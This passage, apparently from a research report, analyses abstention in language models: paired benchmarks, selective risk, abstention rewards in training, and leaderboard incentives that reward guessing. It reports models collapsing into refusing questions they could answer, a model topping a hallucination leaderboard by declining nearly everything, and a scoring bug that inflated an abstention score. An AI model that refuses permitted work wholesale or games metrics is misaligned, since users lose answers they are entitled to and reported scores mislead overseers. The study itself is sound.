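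Their benchmark has 263 pairs of tasks in simulated software environments. The two tasks in a pair are identical except for one change that makes the second unsafe or impossible to complete properly, such as a missing detail, a broken tool or two conflicting records. The agent should do the first task and refuse or ask for clarification on the second. Paired accuracy counts only the pairs where the agent gets both tasks right, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

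Across 17 models, the agents handled 80.6 per cent of the ordinary tasks correctly but abstained correctly on only 59.1 per cent of the altered ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best paired accuracy, at 59.5 per cent. Agents abstained about as often when the task would change data as when it only asked for information. Under Chow's rule, they should have required more certainty before actions where a mistake would do more harm.

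The gap partly reflects a difference in the agents' thresholds for acting. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 90.5 per cent of the ordinary tasks and 65.4 per cent of the altered ones right, while Claude Opus 4.7 got 76.5 and 79.0 per cent. Each agent's two scores add up to almost the same total, and their paired accuracies are also almost equal. The agents seem about equally good at telling the two kinds of task apart, but Gemini is more likely to act.

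Liu and colleagues conclude that abstention is largely independent of the ability to solve tasks. Their main evidence is that models that completed the ordinary task in a pair were, if anything, slightly less likely to abstain correctly on the altered one, with an average within-model correlation of −0.10. This test compares tasks within each model, whereas *Safetywashing* compares weaker models with stronger ones. A general readiness to act would also produce a slightly negative correlation, since it helps a model complete the ordinary task but makes it less likely to abstain on the altered one.

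The comparison across model generations gave mixed results. In the GPT-5 and DeepSeek families, newer models completed more tasks but were worse at abstaining. In the Claude and Gemini families, correct abstention rose by 13 and 22 points, but the newer models were also from larger and more expensive tiers, so general capability may have contributed to the gains.

The comparison between open and closed models is better evidence for a separate skill. Open models, whose weights anyone can download, completed about the same share of the ordinary tasks as closed models (81.2 and 79.6 per cent). But the closed models abstained correctly on 62.4 per cent of the altered tasks, and the open models on 53.1 per cent. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) found a wider gap between two small models. Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B were almost equally accurate at calling software functions, at 54.5 and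 55.5 per cent, but when no function was suitable, Mistral abstained in 46 per cent of cases and Llama in 79 per cent.

A fourth model scored 97.5 per cent for abstention in the same evaluation, but the researchers discarded the result. The scoring program couldn't read that model's format, so it had counted unrecognised function calls as decisions not to act.

### A tiny model that rarely hallucinates

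A model can get a similarly flattering score honestly, by declining nearly everything. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe a benchmark of 6,000 difficult factual questions on 42 topics, from law to software engineering. They work at Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. The models have no search tools, and the prompt tells them that it is better to abstain than to answer wrongly. The benchmark's main score is

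index = 100 × (right answers − wrong answers) / all questions

An abstention scores 0, so a model gains by answering whenever it has more than a 50 per cent chance of being right. That threshold is far too low for an insurer that tolerates 3 per cent errors. Jackson and colleagues also report a hallucination rate:

hallucination rate = wrong answers / all questions not answered correctly

They acknowledge that a model that never answered would score 0 on the index, which would have placed it fourth of the 36 they tested. They consider this a rare case because every model attempted at least 42 per cent of the questions.

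In May 2026, the Chinese lab OpenBMB released MiniCPM5-1B, a model with only a billion parameters. According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenBMB has released MiniCPM5-1B (Non-reasoning), the leading 1B open-weights model* (2026), it scored −1 on the index by declining the vast majority of the questions, while models of similar size scored between −70 and −89. It has the lowest hallucination rate of any model, 1 per cent, on the leaderboard for the benchmark's original version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*. These figures imply that it answered at most about 1 per cent of the questions correctly.

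A user asked on the model's download page how it could beat the best models in the world. OpenBMB replied that a small model can get such a result by often saying it doesn't know, and that people should read the figure together with the answer rate and accuracy. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) recommends the same for research papers, because a model with 85 per cent accuracy that abstains on 5 per cent of questions behaves differently from one with the same accuracy that abstains on 40 per cent.

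Artificial Analysis (2026) reported more complete figures for OpenBMB's next model, MiniCPM5-2B, which attempted 29 per cent of the questions and got 8 per cent of the full set right. The table compares it with the leading model from the benchmark's launch in 2025 and a top model from 2026, all on the original version of the benchmark. The entries for wrong answers and some of the rates are approximations calculated from published figures.

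| | MiniCPM5-2B | Claude 4.1 Opus | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, of all questions | 8% | 36% | 67% |
| Wrong, of all questions | 20% | 31% | 24% |
| Index | −12 | 5 | 43 |
| Hallucination rate | 22% | 49% | 73% |
| Wrong, of the questions it answered (selective risk) | 70% | 46% | 26% |

The hallucination rate ranks the three models in the opposite order to selective risk. MiniCPM5-2B has by far the lowest hallucination rate, but about seven in ten of the answers it gives are wrong. Fable 5.1's answers are far more trustworthy, but it usually answers even when it lacks the knowledge to do so. Most of the rise in the index between the two Claude models came from greater knowledge, since right answers rose by 31 points and wrong ones fell by only about 7. Someone who used the index alone could easily mistake this rise for a large advance in abstention.

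Among the newest models, too, a model with more knowledge can be worse at abstaining on questions it can't answer. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, an October 2026 version that drops questions most models had learned to answer, ranks Gemini 4 Carbon first, with an index of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11 per cent. Those figures imply that it gets about 59 per cent of the questions right and that about 7 per cent of the answers it gives are wrong. Fable 5.1 gets more questions right, at 68 per cent, but about 24 per cent of its answers are wrong. Gemini may be better at distinguishing the questions it can answer from those it can't, or Google may just have trained it to be more cautious. Telling which would require confidence scores and a measure such as AUROC, not just a single answer rate per model.

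These results suggest that skill at abstaining is partly separate from general capability. Models with equal accuracy can differ widely in how well they abstain, and making a model larger does little on its own to improve abstention. The evidence for this separation is stronger for the behaviour of abstaining than for the underlying ability to recognise likely errors, which may well improve with capability.

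### Would a perfect model need to abstain?

Rabanser and colleagues answer the objection that research on reliability is redundant because models will become reliable anyway if capabilities keep improving. The objection rests on the fact that a model that is always right is also perfectly consistent, and can be perfectly calibrated by claiming certainty every time.

They agree that this holds at 100 per cent accuracy but think it almost never matters in practice, because current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks and researchers keep designing harder tests as models improve. Two imperfect models with the same accuracy can be very different to work with. One may always fail on the same identifiable tasks, which a company can avoid giving it, while the other fails on different tasks each time.

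The reply is weaker when the job stays the same. At the Postal Service, better recognition has removed most of the need for deferral, and abstention research on such a job loses value as models improve. Abstention research as a whole keeps its value mainly because organisations then move on to harder jobs, where the models fail again.

The objection also has a limit that Rabanser and colleagues don't mention. Even a perfect model couldn't work out the weight of a dog that the owner hasn't described. The best it could do is ask, so it would have to be perfect at abstaining on questions like this. More capability helps here only if it makes a model better at noticing what is missing and willing to say so, and the *AbstentionBench* results cast doubt on whether it does.

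### A separate skill can still speed up automation

A low correlation with capability shows that a property doesn't improve automatically as models get stronger, but it doesn't show what organisations do once they have it. The insurer's change to its confidence score improved only discrimination, which is about as separate from general capability as an improvement can be, yet it led to more automation and fewer reviewers.

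The correlation also depends on what developers train for. If they began training all their largest models to abstain, stronger models would abstain better and the correlation would rise, even though the skill would be no closer to general capability than before. Ren and colleagues would regard that as a success, because safety would then improve with scale and researchers could move to other problems. A funder who treats the correlation as fixed could overestimate or underestimate how closely abstention is tied to general capability.

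Ren and colleagues say that a low correlation doesn't show that a safety benchmark is good. Their test measures whether a property improves separately from the model's general capability, so it doesn't capture whether the research makes products more useful or speeds up investment.

Rabanser and colleagues suggest that companies set minimum reliability scores for moving an agent from trial to production, as aviation regulators do for aircraft. Under such a rule, research that raised agents' scores would directly allow more deployment. They warn that companies could use good scores to justify deploying too early. They also expect reliability testing to speed up the development of more capable models, because developers need to know where and why their agents fail before they can improve them.

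## How work on abstention changes the models themselves

Much abstention research does not change the model, which is the strongest technical argument for the pure-safety view. The argument comes from a 2022 list of open problems in AI safety by Hendrycks and Woodside. They observed that many calibration methods work on a fixed model and do not alter its accuracy or internal representations, so calibration research by default does not improve capabilities. They made the same point about anomaly detection. They did not apply this reasoning to abstention, but it extends to any selection rule added to a finished model.

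Suppose a classifier labels 10,000 photographs and gets 9,000 right. An engineer adds a rule that withholds every label with a confidence below 0.8, which removes 700 wrong labels and 1,300 correct ones. The system now issues 8,000 labels with 300 errors, so its error rate has dropped from 10 per cent to 3.75 per cent. But the rule only withholds labels and doesn't change the classifier. If the engineer deleted the rule, the system would issue the same 10,000 labels as before, including the 1,000 errors.

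The argument also holds for a language model if developers do not change the model itself. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) had an unaltered Qwen3-14B produce one answer to each of 2,000 trivia questions. They compared two ways of deciding which answers to release. One used the model's own estimate, after calibration, that its answer was true. The other used a separate selector trained on 8,000 earlier answers to predict which were correct. Averaged over two confidence thresholds, using the selector raised the share of questions with a released answer from 20.2 to 30.9 per cent and lowered the error rate among those answers from 23.0 to 14.5 per cent. Users would have received correct answers to about 26 per cent of the questions instead of 16, with no more wrong ones, even though the model had not improved at trivia.

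The selector transferred poorly to a second set of questions, where 43 per cent of the answers it released were wrong and the system would have scored better by releasing none. Keeping the model fixed rules out one kind of capability gain, but it doesn't ensure that the selection rule is safe to rely on.

### Paying a model to say "I don't know"

A growing body of work instead trains the language model itself to abstain, usually by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a question several times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds of response more likely. Let a right answer earn 1, a wrong answer −λ and "I don't know" 0. If the model has a probability p of being right, the expected reward for answering is p − λ(1 − p), so answering pays when

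p > λ / (1 + λ)

This is Chow's rule with the loss for abstaining set at 1/(1 + λ). A penalty of 1 makes answering worthwhile above 50 per cent confidence, a penalty of 3 above 75 per cent and a penalty of 9 above 90 per cent. With no penalty, guessing beats abstaining whenever the guess has some chance of being right. Some researchers also want to remove this incentive to guess from public benchmarks.

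In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) used a penalty of 1. They compared each model with an untrained version and with one trained for accuracy alone, which lost a point for each abstention or mistake. The figures below are percentages of all questions, averaged over four sets of factual questions.

| | Untrained | Trained for accuracy alone | Trained with three rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
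| Qwen2.5-7B, from memory | 23 right, 61 wrong | 29 right, 71 wrong | 19 right, 13 wrong |
| Llama-3.1-8B, from memory | 32 right, 53 wrong | 37 right, 63 wrong | 31 right, 21 wrong |
| Qwen2.5-7B, with retrieved documents | 39 right, 47 wrong | 48 right, 50 wrong | 38 right, 15 wrong |
| Llama-3.1-8B, with retrieved documents | 38 right, 54 wrong | 52 right, 48 wrong | 44 right, 19 wrong |

Training with three rewards cut wrong answers by more than half in every row. It reduced right answers slightly in three rows and raised them by almost 7 points in the last. Training for accuracy alone always produced the most right answers, so a developer who wanted a stronger model would not choose the abstention reward. An accuracy benchmark would usually show a small loss, but because that benchmark counts every abstention as a failure, it can hide an improvement in the answers the model does give.

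### Better answers or better abstention

Wei and colleagues credited their results to the models' improved recognition of what they know. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, tested this explanation by splitting the final error rate into parts. Let r₀ be the model's error rate before training, when it answers everything, and c its coverage afterwards. Let A be the number of wrong answers that training corrected, minus the right ones it spoiled, as a share of the questions the model still answers. Let D be the share of the withheld questions that the original model would have got wrong. Then

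selective risk = r₀/c − A − D · (1 − c)/c

Suppose a model gets 500 of 1,000 questions wrong. After training, it answers 600 and declines 400. It would have got 336 of the declined questions wrong, so D is 84 per cent. Among the 600 it answers, training has corrected 30 more answers than it spoiled, so A is 5 per cent. That leaves 500 − 336 − 30 = 134 errors, an error rate of 22 per cent. Without the 30 corrections, the rate would have been 27 per cent.

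These figures are close to what Zhang and colleagues found. Across three models and three sets of factual questions, D averaged 84.3 per cent for Wei and colleagues' method. A selector on the untrained model reached only 59.5 per cent using the probabilities of the words in the answer, but 84.6 per cent using semantic entropy, which samples several answers and measures how much their meanings differ. The trained models were therefore no better at choosing what to withhold than a good selector on the untrained model. The trained models' remaining advantage came from A, which averaged 5 per cent and is zero by definition when the model is fixed.

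The fixed-model argument therefore fails for abstention training. The benefit that a selector couldn't supply was greater accuracy, which Hendrycks and Mazeika would count as general capability. Zhang and colleagues then trained the models for accuracy alone and added a selector afterwards. Their best version used a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations. At the same coverage, this version's error rate was on average 1.5 percentage points lower than that of Wei and colleagues' method, and it did better in 17 of 27 comparisons. All the models were small and the questions were short, so the result may not carry over to agents.

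Splitting the work this way makes it easier to classify, because the accuracy training is capabilities work by any definition and the selector doesn't change the model. But the two interact. Accuracy training often made the model's own confidence signals less informative, particularly in Llama, so the researchers had to fit a new probe to the trained model to keep its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

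An abstention reward can produce a more accurate model that never abstains. Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, trained Granite-3.3-2B, a small IBM model, on competition mathematics with a reward of −0.25 for "I don't know" and −1 for a mistake. Its share of right answers rose from 46 to 66 per cent, but it never abstained. Before this training, the model had said "I don't know" so rarely that there were almost no examples to reinforce. The project counts as safety work if classified by its stated aim, but its measured effect was to make the model better at mathematics.

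### When a model learns to give up

The opposite failure is also common. Jha and colleagues trained two models on multiple-choice medical questions, with different rewards for abstaining. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns −1 and an abstention earns *a*, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when the model's confidence is above (1 + *a*)/2. The table gives the percentages of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

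| Reward for abstaining | Answering pays above | Granite-3.3-2B | Qwen-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49 right, 51 wrong, 0 abstained | 61 right, 39 wrong, 0 abstained |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46 right, 46 wrong, 7 abstained | 60 right, 33 wrong, 7 abstained |
| 0 | 50% | 15 right, 6 wrong, 78 abstained | 56 right, 27 wrong, 16 abstained |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 right, 0 wrong, 100 abstained | 48 right, 10 wrong, 41 abstained |

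The test had only about 100 questions, so small differences mean little, but the steep drop in the Granite column is clear. Before training, Granite answered 47 per cent of the questions correctly and Qwen 68 per cent. Granite began refusing most questions once the break-even confidence rose above its average accuracy, while Qwen's average accuracy stayed above the break-even point throughout.

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* why a model can stop answering questions it knows the answers to. If answering loses points on average, training makes the model less likely to answer, even on easy questions, because the same parameters handle every question. If the model answers with probability a, the training signal on the decision to answer is proportional to a(1 − a), which is 0.25 when a is one half but only about 0.001 when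 a is one in a thousand. A model that has nearly stopped answering therefore gets almost no signal to start again. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting away from the original model, but its effect on that decision shrinks by the same factor.

The researchers reproduced the collapse in Qwen2.5-1.5B. On 500 questions that the model could answer, its median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to below 0.01 within ten training steps. When they forced it to answer, it still got 94 to 97 per cent right. In a control run, they removed the reward signal from the hard questions only, and the model kept answering the easy ones. A larger model collapsed just as quickly and recovered only after more than 6,000 steps. The average reward rises towards zero during such a collapse, because a model that refuses everything loses no points, so a developer who watches only the average reward will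 think training is going well.

Wei and colleagues' models did not collapse. Che and colleagues suggest that the training questions may have been easy enough for answering to earn a positive reward on average. They also note that a common training method, which rescales the rewards within each group of attempts, removes the effect of the penalty's size once answers become rare, so the model learns as if the penalty for a mistake were 1, whatever the designer chose. This makes no difference when the penalty is already 1, as it was in *TruthRL*, but a designer who wanted a model to answer only when it was at least 90 per cent confident could end up with one that aims for a threshold of 50 per cent.

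Making the reward depend on difficulty doesn't move that threshold. *TIAR* (2026) proposes a reward for abstaining of 1 when all the model's attempts at a question fail, 0 when half succeed and −1 when all succeed. This gives the model a stronger incentive to answer very easy questions and abstain on very hard ones, but answering and abstaining still earn the same reward at a 50 per cent success rate.

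Whether a model keeps answering also depends on how fast it improves. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained a small model on grade-school mathematics. At first, 70 per cent of its answers were correct, so answering should have been better than abstaining only if the penalty for a wrong answer was below 0.70/0.30, or about 2.3. With a penalty of about 9, the model ended up saying it didn't know on almost every problem. With a penalty of about 3, it kept answering, apparently because its mathematics improved enough to make answering worthwhile before it had stopped. For logic puzzles with a similar reward structure, they recommend training with lenient scoring until the model is more accurate, then making the scoring stricter. This approach relies on the capability gain to make the stricter scoring workable.

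Che and colleagues' own remedy is to remove the option to abstain during training. The model must answer every question and report its confidence, and the operator applies a confidence threshold only when the system is in use. A reward based on the Brier score encourages accurate confidence reports. Used alone, this reward also favours lower accuracy on hard questions. A model that is right 40 per cent of the time and reports 40 per cent confidence receives 1 − 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.76 on average, but if its accuracy and reported confidence both fall to 10 per cent, it receives 0.91. Che and colleagues therefore have to add a reward of more than 1 for each correct answer.

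With this combined reward, coverage in the 1.5-billion-parameter model rose from 47 to about 80 per cent, and accuracy from 43 to 69 per cent. The method trains the model to report its confidence better and to answer better, and it can't safely drop the training for better answers. Developers who want to improve abstention without raising accuracy therefore have to use fixed models. Fixed models also give operators more control than retraining does, because operators can move a threshold at any time. When Zhang and colleagues retrained models with three different rewards for abstaining, coverage varied by less than 5 percentage points in eight of nine settings.

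### Routing queries and stopping early

A confidence score can also make a system cheaper. The system can send each query to a small model first and pass it to a large one only if the small model's answer looks unreliable. In *FrugalGPT* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), a well-known example, a small scoring model rates each answer before the system pays for a more expensive one. This is deferral to a larger model instead of a person, as in Yang and colleagues' experiments with delegated questions.

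Suppose a small model costs 1 cent a query and gets 80 per cent right, while a large one costs 20 cents and gets 90 per cent right. The small model answers the 70 per cent of queries it is most confident about, getting 95 per cent of them right, and passes the rest to the large model. Those queries are harder, and the large model gets 80 per cent of them right. The average cost is 1 + 0.30 × 20 = 7 cents, and the combined accuracy is 0.70 × 95 + 0.30 × 80 = 90.5 per cent. Without further training of either model, the system is slightly more accurate than the large model alone and costs about a third as much.

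A model can also save computation by abandoning a solution that is unlikely to be right. In *Knowing When to Quit*, Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to estimate, at every point in a solution, the chance that the final answer would be right. The model stops generating when this estimate falls below the value of abstaining. If abstaining is worth 0.3 and the estimate drops to 0.2 after 500 words of a 2,000-word solution, the model avoids generating the other 1,500 words. The probe has roughly 10,000 parameters, compared with billions in the model.

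On a set of olympiad-level problems, the small model Phi-3 got 16 per cent right when it answered everything. When it abstained on 90 per cent of its attempts, 64 per cent of the remaining answers were right, compared with 34 per cent for other ways of abstaining. The method saved somewhat less computation than deciding before the model starts, because it requires part of the solution first. It kept 63 to 86 per cent of the saving from deciding beforehand when the model abstained on 10 per cent of attempts, and 92 to 95 per cent when it abstained on 90 per cent. The same decision to stop reduced both wrong answers and computation.

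*Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that counts phrases such as "impossible to determine" in a model's written reasoning and stops the model when they become unusually frequent. It needs no access to the model's internals. The researchers set the limit using solvable problems, so that the method should interrupt only about 5 per cent of them. Across 12 reasoning models and four sets of mathematics problems, their more aggressive rule stopped 49 to 75 per cent of attempts at unanswerable questions and cut the text the models would have produced on them by 41 to 70 per cent. It interrupted at most 5.5 per cent of attempts at answerable questions. Telling the models to answer only if confident had little effect, and they abstained on 0.5 to 12 per cent of the unanswerable questions.

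The system can then ask the user for the missing information. It can also use the saved computation on other problems.

### Choosing among answers

Confidence scores can raise accuracy even when the system must answer every question. A common way to improve a model's answers is to have it solve the same problem many times and take a majority vote. In *Deep Think with Confidence*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave more confident solutions more weight and discarded the least confident ones. They calculated confidence from the probabilities the model assigns to its next words. One version uses only the probabilities from the end of each solution, because a solution that starts well can still go wrong in its last steps.

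On AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition, the open model GPT-OSS-120B got 91.8 per cent right with a single attempt and 97.0 per cent with a vote among 512 attempts. When the vote counted only the most confident tenth of the solutions, it got 99.9 per cent. The competition has 30 problems, so the gain from filtering was about one problem, and most of the improvement over a single attempt came from ordinary voting. The effect of filtering varied between models and tests. On another competition, the same filter raised DeepSeek-8B from 69.6 to 83.9 per cent but lowered GPT-OSS-120B from 92.9 to 88.9, because a few confident solutions can share the same mistake.

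Fu and colleagues also used the scores to cut unpromising solutions short. This method generated up to 84.7 per cent less text than full voting, with equal or better accuracy.

The fixed-model argument doesn't hold when a system chooses among several answers, because choosing can increase the number of correct answers, while withholding them can't. An engineer could use a score from an abstention paper to make that choice and build a stronger system without changing the model's weights. The improvement would show up on Hendrycks and Mazeika's test because the system would get more questions right.

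Developers can also use confidence as a training reward. In *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025), Zhao, Kang and colleagues rewarded a model for its own certainty instead of checking its answers against a key. If more confident attempts are usually right, this training makes right answers more common, even on problems without an answer key. The measure of certainty is closely related to the averages Fu and colleagues started from.

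Using a confidence score as a reward can also make the score less useful for abstention. The model gets more reward for being certain, whether or not it is right, so training can raise its confidence in wrong answers as well as right ones. A confidence threshold then catches fewer mistakes. To use such a model with deferral, an operator would need to recheck its scores on questions with known answers.

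### Which gains came from abstention research

Early stopping, which saves computation, is the method that draws most on abstention research. Davidov and colleagues start from work on selective classification by El-Yaniv and Wiener and by Geifman and El-Yaniv, and adapt its trade-off between coverage and accuracy to text that a model writes one word at a time. Xie and colleagues build on Kirichenko and colleagues' finding that models often express doubt in their reasoning without abstaining, and use the same paper's technique of removing information from solvable problems.

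Routing has the same mathematical structure as deferral, but companies have a reason to develop it even if they have no interest in abstention, because large models cost more to run. Confidence-weighted voting grew out of work on sampling many solutions and judging their quality. Its scores need only the word probabilities that the model already produces, so Fu and colleagues could probably have built their method even if nobody had studied abstention. Methods that use confidence as a reward could probably have been developed without that research too.

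This limits how much of the past gain anyone can attribute to abstention research, but it helps less in deciding whether to fund new work. A method that separates right answers from wrong ones more accurately would improve all four uses, and an engineer could add it to a router or a voting system as easily as to a rule for abstaining. Work on how a system should behave after it abstains, such as what to show the radiologist or which missing fact to request, would do much less to improve a voting system.

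## Whether companies would do this work anyway, and where the revenue goes

A better confidence score is worth money to companies that sell AI, because it can save computation, improve answers and let customers automate more work. People who regard abstention research as capabilities work under a safety label conclude that companies will fund it themselves, so safety funders needn't, and that the income it brings in will pay for stronger models.

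These conclusions weaken each other. Suppose a project produces a selection rule six months before companies would have found it. The project brings forward six months of prevented errors and six months of revenue. If companies would have found the rule in the same week, the project does almost no good or harm. Abstention research can speed up AI only where companies would have done it later, which is also where it prevents the most errors.

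### Why accuracy tests reward guessing

Companies may not make their models abstain often enough. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), by a group based mostly at OpenAI, argues that models keep inventing facts partly because developers tune and compare them on tests that give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". On such a test, a model that doesn't know a stranger's birthday does better to guess, since it has a 1 in 365 chance of scoring a point.

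Kalai and colleagues checked ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Its instructions could lead the model to score an abstention below a fair answer that contains invented facts.

They propose that tests take off points for wrong answers, as Wei and colleagues did in training. The test's designer first chooses the confidence threshold t above which a model should answer, then works out the penalty L. A model whose confidence is exactly t should gain nothing on average by answering, so

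t · 1 − (1 − t) · L = 0

and therefore

L = t / (1 − t)

For example, a threshold of 90 per cent requires a penalty of nine points, so guessing a birthday would lose almost nine points on average.

Some standardised exams for students have used penalties like this. The newer part of the proposal is to state the penalty in the question. The right threshold depends on the use, since a made-up acronym does less damage than a wrong weight limit for a lift. Developers would struggle to agree on one figure, but if the question states the penalty, a single model can adjust its caution and do well at every threshold. Kalai and colleagues also want these penalties in the mainstream tests, because a separate hallucination test has little influence when all the prominent tests reward guessing.

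Models start to invent facts before anyone tests them. The same group proved, for a simplified setting, that a model that has completed only its first stage of training will get wrong at least roughly the share of arbitrary facts that appeared exactly once in its training data. If 20 per cent of birthdays appeared once, the model should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. Later training and web search can reduce these errors, but marking models on accuracy gives developers less reason to reduce them.

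### What caution costs on a leaderboard

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's small models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The last row is calculated from the others.

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Wrong, of the questions it answered (selective risk) | 54% | 76% |

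A leaderboard that ranks models by accuracy would put o4-mini above the newer model, although o4-mini makes almost three times as many mistakes. If models lost a point for each mistake, the newer model would score −4 and o4-mini −51. A model that declined every question would score higher than both, at 0.

The group repeated the comparison in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a version of the work published in Nature. With the questions unchanged, o4-mini was again more accurate, at 20.6 per cent to GPT-5-mini's 16.0 per cent. The researchers then added an instruction to guess if unsure, because only correct answers earned credit. GPT-5-mini almost stopped abstaining and became the more accurate model, at 21.8 per cent to 20.2 per cent. Its lower accuracy had come from its reluctance to guess, not from less knowledge.

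They also tested whether a developer would want to adopt a simple abstention method. A model answers each question twice, judges whether the two answers agree, and abstains if they don't. The table gives results on SimpleQA for four leading models of early 2026. The shares of wrong answers are estimated from the published scores.

| | Right, without and with the method | Wrong, without and with the method |
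|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71%, 61% | 28%, 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49%, 42% | 44%, 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49%, 36% | 47%, 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37%, 34% | 30%, 20% |

Three of the four models made about two-thirds fewer mistakes, and all four would have dropped on an accuracy leaderboard. When questions came with a stated penalty of 1, 3 or 9 for mistakes, the method raised every model's score. It also raised scores slightly when the stated penalty was zero, but there the researchers had the model choose the better of its two answers instead of abstaining, so the method was partly different.

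The unaided models were badly overconfident. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, all four scored below zero even when told that a mistake would lose them three or nine points.

These results explain why companies might do too little work on abstention. Scoring models on accuracy has weakened the commercial reason to train it but hasn't removed that reason. OpenAI had already released a model that declined to answer half the questions on a hard test, which lowered its accuracy somewhat. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 used a net score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones. Kalai and colleagues themselves write that hallucination rates have fallen substantially since the early models.

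### A headline index that gives some credit

Since then, at least one prominent ranking has changed. Artificial Analysis added the AA-Omniscience benchmark to its headline Intelligence Index, in a revision described in *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*. When Jackson and colleagues launched the benchmark in November 2025, they complained that leaving errors unpenalised encourages AI companies to have their models attempt every question.

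According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, AA-Omniscience still makes up 15 per cent of the Intelligence Index in version 5.0.1, which was in use in November 2026. Ten of those percentage points depend on accuracy and five on a low hallucination rate.

Suppose a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly and 25 wrongly, and declines 25. It gave wrong answers to half of the 50 questions it didn't get right, so its hallucination rate is 50 per cent. It earns 5 of the 10 points for accuracy and 2.5 of the 5 points for hallucination rate, for a total of 7.5 out of 15. Its developer then trains it to decline ten more questions, of which it would have got two right and eight wrong. It now has 48 right answers, 17 wrong ones and 35 abstentions, and earns 4.8 + 5 × 35/52, or about 8.2 points. If all 15 points were for accuracy, its score would have dropped from 7.5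 to 7.2.

The confidence at which guessing starts to pay depends on the model. If R is the share of questions it gets right and H its hallucination rate, one more guess raises the index only when the chance of being right is above

1 / (3 − 2R − H)

This is 67 per cent for the model in the example before the extra training, and about 100 per cent for a model with many right answers and a high hallucination rate, such as Claude Fable 5.1. An extra right answer raises such a model's accuracy, but it also raises the hallucination rate by removing an abstention from the small pool of questions used to calculate it, and the two effects roughly cancel. This is an accident of the formula, and no customer would want a model to withhold an answer that is certainly right.

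Cutting the hallucination rate from 70 to 10 per cent would add three points to a 100-point index. This reward is small, but it could change the ranking of closely matched models.

Most of the other 85 per cent gives no credit for abstaining. HLE-Diamond, a set of difficult academic questions, counts only right answers, and several of the coding and science tests are pass or fail. AA-Briefcase, a set of long office tasks that makes up another 15 per cent, doesn't let agents ask the user questions. Agents may abandon a task they conclude is impossible, but the instructions forbid abandoning one because it is difficult. An agent unsure which of two budgets to use has to pick one and note the assumption, even if the sensible thing would be to ask a colleague.

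AutomationBench-AA, which makes up 5 per cent of the index, penalises cautious agents less. It tests work across simulated business software. An agent that breaks any protected condition gets zero for the task. Otherwise it gets credit for each objective it completes, so an agent that stops halfway can keep half the credit. Overall, though, the index gives developers a clearer reason to teach models to say "I don't know" about facts than to teach agents to stop and ask.

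### Whether customers want it

Wei Xing, an AI researcher at the University of Sheffield, made the commercial objection in a Science news story excerpted in Slashdot's *AI hallucinates because it's trained to fake answers it doesn't know*: "Fixing hallucinations would kill the product." The story suggests that users might look for answers elsewhere if ChatGPT admitted ignorance too often, and OpenAI was still trying to gain users and become profitable.

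The SimpleQA figures probably make this prediction look more plausible than it is. A model that declines half of a set of obscure questions will decline far fewer of the questions people normally ask. It can also search the web before declining. Still, a company that measures success by how often people come back has a reason to set a low confidence threshold for answering.

Business customers differ in how much they value accuracy. Fortune (2023) reported that customers of Jasper, a Texas company that sells AI writing tools for marketing, often said the AI had come up with angles they would never have thought of. A cautious model might lose that benefit. For a customer who cared about accuracy, Jasper might offer a model from Anthropic instead. Orlick, speaking for Jasper, was counting on large developers such as Google to put resources into improving accuracy, because a search engine needs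 a high standard of factual content. So reliability was already a selling point in 2023, and at least one smaller firm was content to let large developers pay to improve it.

Customers will pay to avoid errors that harm them. Suppose a landlord who screens tenants with AI gains 1 from each right decision and loses 1 from each wrong one. The landlord wants the system to decide whenever it is more than 50 per cent confident. But the rejected applicant also loses 8 from a wrong decision. The total loss from an error is then 9, and by the formula L = t/(1 − t), where L is that loss and t is the confidence threshold, the threshold should be 90 per cent. At 70 per cent confidence, an automatic decision gains the landlord 0.4 on average, while the landlord and applicant together lose 2.0.

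A developer who listens to the landlord will therefore make its system abstain sometimes, but not often enough. Legal liability reduces this problem if it makes the landlord or the developer pay for the applicant's loss.

### The kinds that companies neglect

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) offers some evidence of what companies study. The researchers collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, with authors at five large AI companies or six American universities. They searched titles and abstracts for words that indicate particular risks, and divided the credit for each paper according to where its authors worked. The last column is calculated from their counts.

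| | University papers | Company papers | Companies' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All generative AI | 3,578 | 1,527 | 30% |
| Accuracy, including hallucinations and coding errors | 28 | 24 | 46% |
| Finance | 36 | 9 | 20% |
| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 15% |

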